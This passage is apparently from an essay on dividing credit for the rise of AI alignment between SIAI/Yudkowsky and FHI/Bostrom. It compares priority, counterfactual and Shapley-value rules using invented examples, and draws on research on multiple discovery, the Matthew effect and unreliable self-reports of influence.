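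Marcus Hutter, who had supervised both Legg and Leike, may have done as much as FHI to bring these researchers together. In 2016 he wrote a prize-winning paper with Leike, Orseau and another colleague. Orseau and Armstrong used his mathematical framework for their general definitions and idealized agent. Hutter's students and collaborators already shared a language for discussing the behavior of very intelligent agents, and some of them would have known each other without Oxford's help.

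Leike's career shows how hard it is to separate these influences. He moved to DeepMind soon after FHI hired him but kept his link to FHI, and a photograph in Sandberg's history shows him back there in January 2018, in a discussion about AI safety. He carried ideas between the two places, but DeepMind could easily have found him through Hutter or Orseau, without FHI.

Allan Dafoe is a better example of what FHI added. In 2016, while at Yale, he and FHI's Carrick Flynn set up a research group on the global politics of AI. He later ran FHI's governance program, then went to work on AI governance at DeepMind. DeepMind could find people to prove theorems about learning agents in many other places, but few people had Dafoe's experience in AI governance, and he had gained much of it at FHI.

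## Why different ways of dividing credit give different answers

People who agree on every date, grant and quotation in this dispute can still disagree about who deserves the credit, because different ways of dividing it can give different answers. People who favor SIAI usually ask who was first, and people who favor Bostrom usually ask what would have happened without his book. A third method, the Shapley value from game theory, divides credit for a result that several people produced together.

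### Three rules

The simplest rule is originating credit, which goes to whoever had the idea first. Applying this rule requires only dates and a decision about what counts as the same idea.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines a contributor's counterfactual credit as the value of the world with that contributor minus the value of the world without it.

The Shapley value averages many such subtractions. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and write down how much each one adds to the total on arrival. Then do the same for every other possible order of arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of the amounts he or she added. In symbols, the share of contributor i is

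φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the number of people in a group S, and v(S) is what that group would achieve by itself. The sum covers every group that leaves out i, from nobody at all to everybody else. The second bracket is what i adds by joining the group. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. (An exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1.)

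Sempere prefers this rule because the shares always add up to the total and equivalent contributors get equal shares. The rule ignores who arrived first, which he expects to be its most controversial feature.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, since nobody can measure recognition this way. Suppose SIAI's early arguments alone would have produced 20 units of recognition, an academic book alone would have produced 30, and the two together produced 100.

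Without the arguments, 30 of the 100 units of recognition would remain, so their counterfactual credit is 70. Without the book, 20 would remain, so its credit is 80. These credits add up to 150 because the 50 units that needed both contributions (100 − 20 − 30) are counted twice, once for each contribution.

The Shapley value averages what each contribution adds across the two possible orders. The arguments add 20 if they come first and 70 if they come second, an average of 45. The book adds 30 or 80, an average of 55. Each therefore gets credit for what it would have achieved alone plus half of the 50 that required both.

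If either contribution alone would have produced all 100 units, taking one away changes nothing, so each gets zero counterfactual credit. Under the Shapley rule, each adds 100 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets the average, 50. Sempere makes the same point with Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time.

| Rule | Each much weaker alone | Either enough alone |
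|---|---|---|
| Whoever was first | Arguments 100, book 0 | Arguments 100, book 0 |
| Counterfactual | Arguments 70, book 80 | Arguments 0, book 0 |
| Shapley | Arguments 45, book 55 | Arguments 50, book 50 |

In the first case, an admirer of Yudkowsky and an admirer of Bostrom could both be right that most of the recognition would never have come without the man each admires. They would be wrong only if they thought this left less credit for the other man. Someone who says that progress in AI would have brought the recognition by itself is describing something like the second case, with a third contributor added.

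### What is wrong with each rule

Applied strictly, the rule of rewarding whoever was first gives the credit to Wiener, Good or Turing rather than to either institute. It also rewards work that nobody used. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, many of the scientist Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown after his death, so his colleagues gained nothing from them and others had to make them again.

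Counterfactual credit can excuse everybody. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, where the first release does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so none of them is to blame. The Shapley rule instead gives each of them a tenth of the blame. People use counterfactual reasoning when they defend the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI by saying that somebody would have built these systems anyway. That may be a good reason to think the founders made little difference, but the same defense would work equally well for every company in the race.

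The Shapley value also has a weakness, because its answer depends on how we count the contributors. If we treat SIAI's side in the first case as two contributors, Yudkowsky's essays and the forum that spread them, each worthless without the other, their combined share rises from 45 to about 53 and the book's falls from 55 to about 47. SIAI's side now gets more credit than the book, though the history is the same. Sempere found a similar effect in a made-up vaccination campaign, where a charity's share fell from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when he counted the government as ten agencies instead of one.

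The rule also averages over orders that could not have happened. For example, Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal in 2014, so the proposal had to come first. The rule also requires a value for every possible group of contributors. Ten contributors can form more than a thousand groups, and nearly all of those groups never existed.

The Shapley rule is also not always a good guide to what to do next. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They could fund a joint project that needs both gifts and produces 15 units of good, or two smaller projects that produce 10 each. If they both want as much counterfactual credit as possible, they choose the joint project, since each can claim all 15. Under the Shapley rule, each would get only 7.5 for the joint project, so they choose the smaller ones and produce 20 in total. This example is Sempere's, and it supports his case for the Shapley rule. But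 if Bob has already given his money to the joint project, Alice would add 15 units by joining him and only 10 by funding a smaller project, yet she would still get more Shapley credit for the smaller project. A donor who wants to repeat the success of AI alignment usually arrives when most of the other contributors have already committed, so she should look at the difference her own money would make.

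### Could Bostrom have written the book without SIAI?

Without SIAI, Bostrom probably would still have written some book about superintelligence. He was thinking about the subject before SIAI existed, and only one of the book's six main ideas, coherent extrapolated volition, clearly belongs to Yudkowsky. But the book would have been weaker on how a harmless-sounding goal can go wrong, and Bostrom would have had fewer people to test his drafts on.

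The book's readers would have been different too, and this probably matters more. Tallinn and Karnofsky both knew SIAI's arguments years before it came out. Without SIAI, much of this prepared audience would have been missing, and an almost identical book might have had a fraction of the effect, as in the first invented case.

Conversely, SIAI's arguments might have found another respectable advocate without Bostrom. They had already begun to attract some, such as Huw Price at Cambridge and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, but neither had a long book nearly ready. Russell's appeared in 2019, although he might have written it sooner if Bostrom's had not existed. A delay of one to five years seems a reasonable guess.

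Another of Sempere's examples shows how much the division of credit depends on the number of possible substitutes. An organization has a job worth 100 units and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do, so no applicant makes a counterfactual difference. The Shapley rule gives 75 units to the organization and about 8 to each applicant, including the two who aren't hired. With only one applicant, the organization and the applicant get 50 each. Similarly, if several academics could have done what Bostrom did, most of the credit goes to SIAI for supplying something to advocate, but if several people could have supplied the arguments and only Bostrom could have made them respectable, most of it goes to him.

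### How often do people make the same discovery?

Research on scientific discovery gives some idea of how replaceable people are. The sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", meaning that if one person had not made a discovery, someone else would have. He had collected 264 cases in which scientists made the same discovery independently.

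In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested this on a much larger scale. They selected 12,564 influential papers that had each displaced an older work, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. Then they looked for papers that had displaced the same work. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for instance, each reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematics in the 1930s. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions, but that funding and collaboration affect how and when they happen. Their measure is rather loose, because two papers can displace the same work without containing the same discovery.

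Estimates for ordinary research are much lower. Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?* and settles on about 2% to 3% of papers. He calculates that if somebody drops an idea and the chance of another person publishing it is 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years. For an obviously important idea, the chance of publication might be 10% a year, which leaves only a 12% chance that it stays unpublished for 20 years. Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to be lost are those whose importance people recognize only in hindsight.

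AI alignment in 2000 was close to that description, since hardly any AI researcher thought it mattered. Yet Bostrom in 1998, Hibbard in 2001 and Omohundro in 2007 all published parts of the argument, so the basic question looks like one of Merton's multiples. SIAI's ten years of sustained work on it, with an institute and a readership, does not look like a multiple, because nobody else tried anything similar in that decade. After 2012, others must have become much more likely to notice the problem. SIAI can therefore claim a head start of about ten years on the work, but a much shorter one on the idea.

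Merton was careful about calling discoveries "inevitable". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he points out that we hear about the scientists who solved a problem but rarely about how many others were trying, and that with fewer people working on it, a discovery might have taken much longer. He also rejects the idea that all the discoverers but one are superfluous, because scientists overlook many findings the first time and a second or third announcement makes it more likely that somebody will listen. This seems true of AI alignment, where Wiener, Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all had to make overlapping arguments before many people paid attention. That is a reason to doubt that any one of them alone would have been enough.

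### Credit goes to people who already have it

Even if everyone agreed on a rule, they might apply it to a distorted record. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets most of the credit. Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. *The Matthew Effect in Science* draws largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. Early in one physicist's career, people credited better-known men with things he had also worked out, and later they credited him with other people's ideas.

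*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment measuring how much an author's name affects peer review. Researchers were asked to review a finance paper that the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith had written with a little-known colleague at the same university. The reviewers all read the same text but saw different author names.

| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejecting it |
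|---|---|
| The Nobel laureate | 23% |
| No name | 48% |
| The little-known colleague | 65% |

This seems to be good evidence that Bostrom could get a hearing for arguments people had ignored when Yudkowsky made them. But Bostrom was not a Nobel laureate, and a university's name may count for much less than a person's. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) asked 4,147 scientists to rate research summaries and found little sign that a prestigious institution improved the ratings.

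In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) also found a small effect. They compared papers that scientists published before winning a prestigious appointment with similar papers by scientists who did not win it. The appointment raised citations by 12%, according to MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, and by more in new areas of research, where readers had more reason to be unsure about quality. The risk from superintelligence was a new area in 2014. All three groups studied how scientists judged short academic work, so their results are only weak evidence of how a software billionaire judged a book from Oxford.

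The Matthew effect leads people to overrate Bostrom as an originator. Readers who first met instrumental convergence in *Superintelligence* tend to remember it as his idea, although he credited Omohundro. Merton thought the effect was partly unjust but also useful, because well-known scientists help others find important work among thousands of papers. His example is Sigmund Freud, who drew attention to a wide range of ideas, most of which other people had also had. If Bostrom did the same for AI alignment, he should get legitimating credit for it, even if every idea in the book came from someone else.

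### Why people remember books

Much of the evidence about influence consists of people explaining, years later, what changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychological research and concluded that people are sometimes unaware that something has affected them. According to the part of the paper's abstract reproduced in *The limits of introspection*, people explain a response by relying on their theories about what usually causes it. Other psychologists have defended this kind of testimony, particularly when people give it at the time, but few of the accounts in the dispute over FHI and MIRI date from then.

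When people are asked what convinced them, a book is an easy answer because most people believe that books change minds. A book also has a title, an author and a publication date, unlike two years of reading a forum or a colleague who kept raising the same worry at lunch. Someone who was mostly convinced by 2013 may still date the change to the summer of 2014, when he read *Superintelligence* and lost his remaining doubts. He would then give the book credit that belongs partly to whoever had been arguing with him before.

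People also forget who told them things. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment with invented tweets about chocolate milk, in which more than 40% of the participants could not remember the professional affiliation of the person making the claim. Someone choosing a career would presumably pay more attention than these participants, who had no reason to care about chocolate milk. Still, a person who learned an argument from a stranger's comment in 2010 could easily credit it to someone famous later.

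This bias takes the most credit from people like Carl Shulman, who influenced others largely through conversation and comments on their drafts. It does not simply favor Bostrom over Yudkowsky, since *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is at least as memorable as *Superintelligence*. In the 2020 survey, respondents named people they had interacted with about twice as often as pieces of writing. If people remember writing more easily than personal contact, the real difference was larger.

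Statements about one's own credit need even more care. Merton noticed that when a biographer says a scientist didn't care who was first, the biography often describes a quarrel over priority a few pages later. The surgeon William Halsted had a reputation for not caring, but he wrote in a letter that his work on cocaine as an anesthetic came five or six years before another man's.

Records from the time, where they exist, are a better guide than later accounts. Sam Altman credited only Bostrom in 2015, but eight years later he credited Yudkowsky instead, and the later statement alone would not show that he had ever credited Bostrom.
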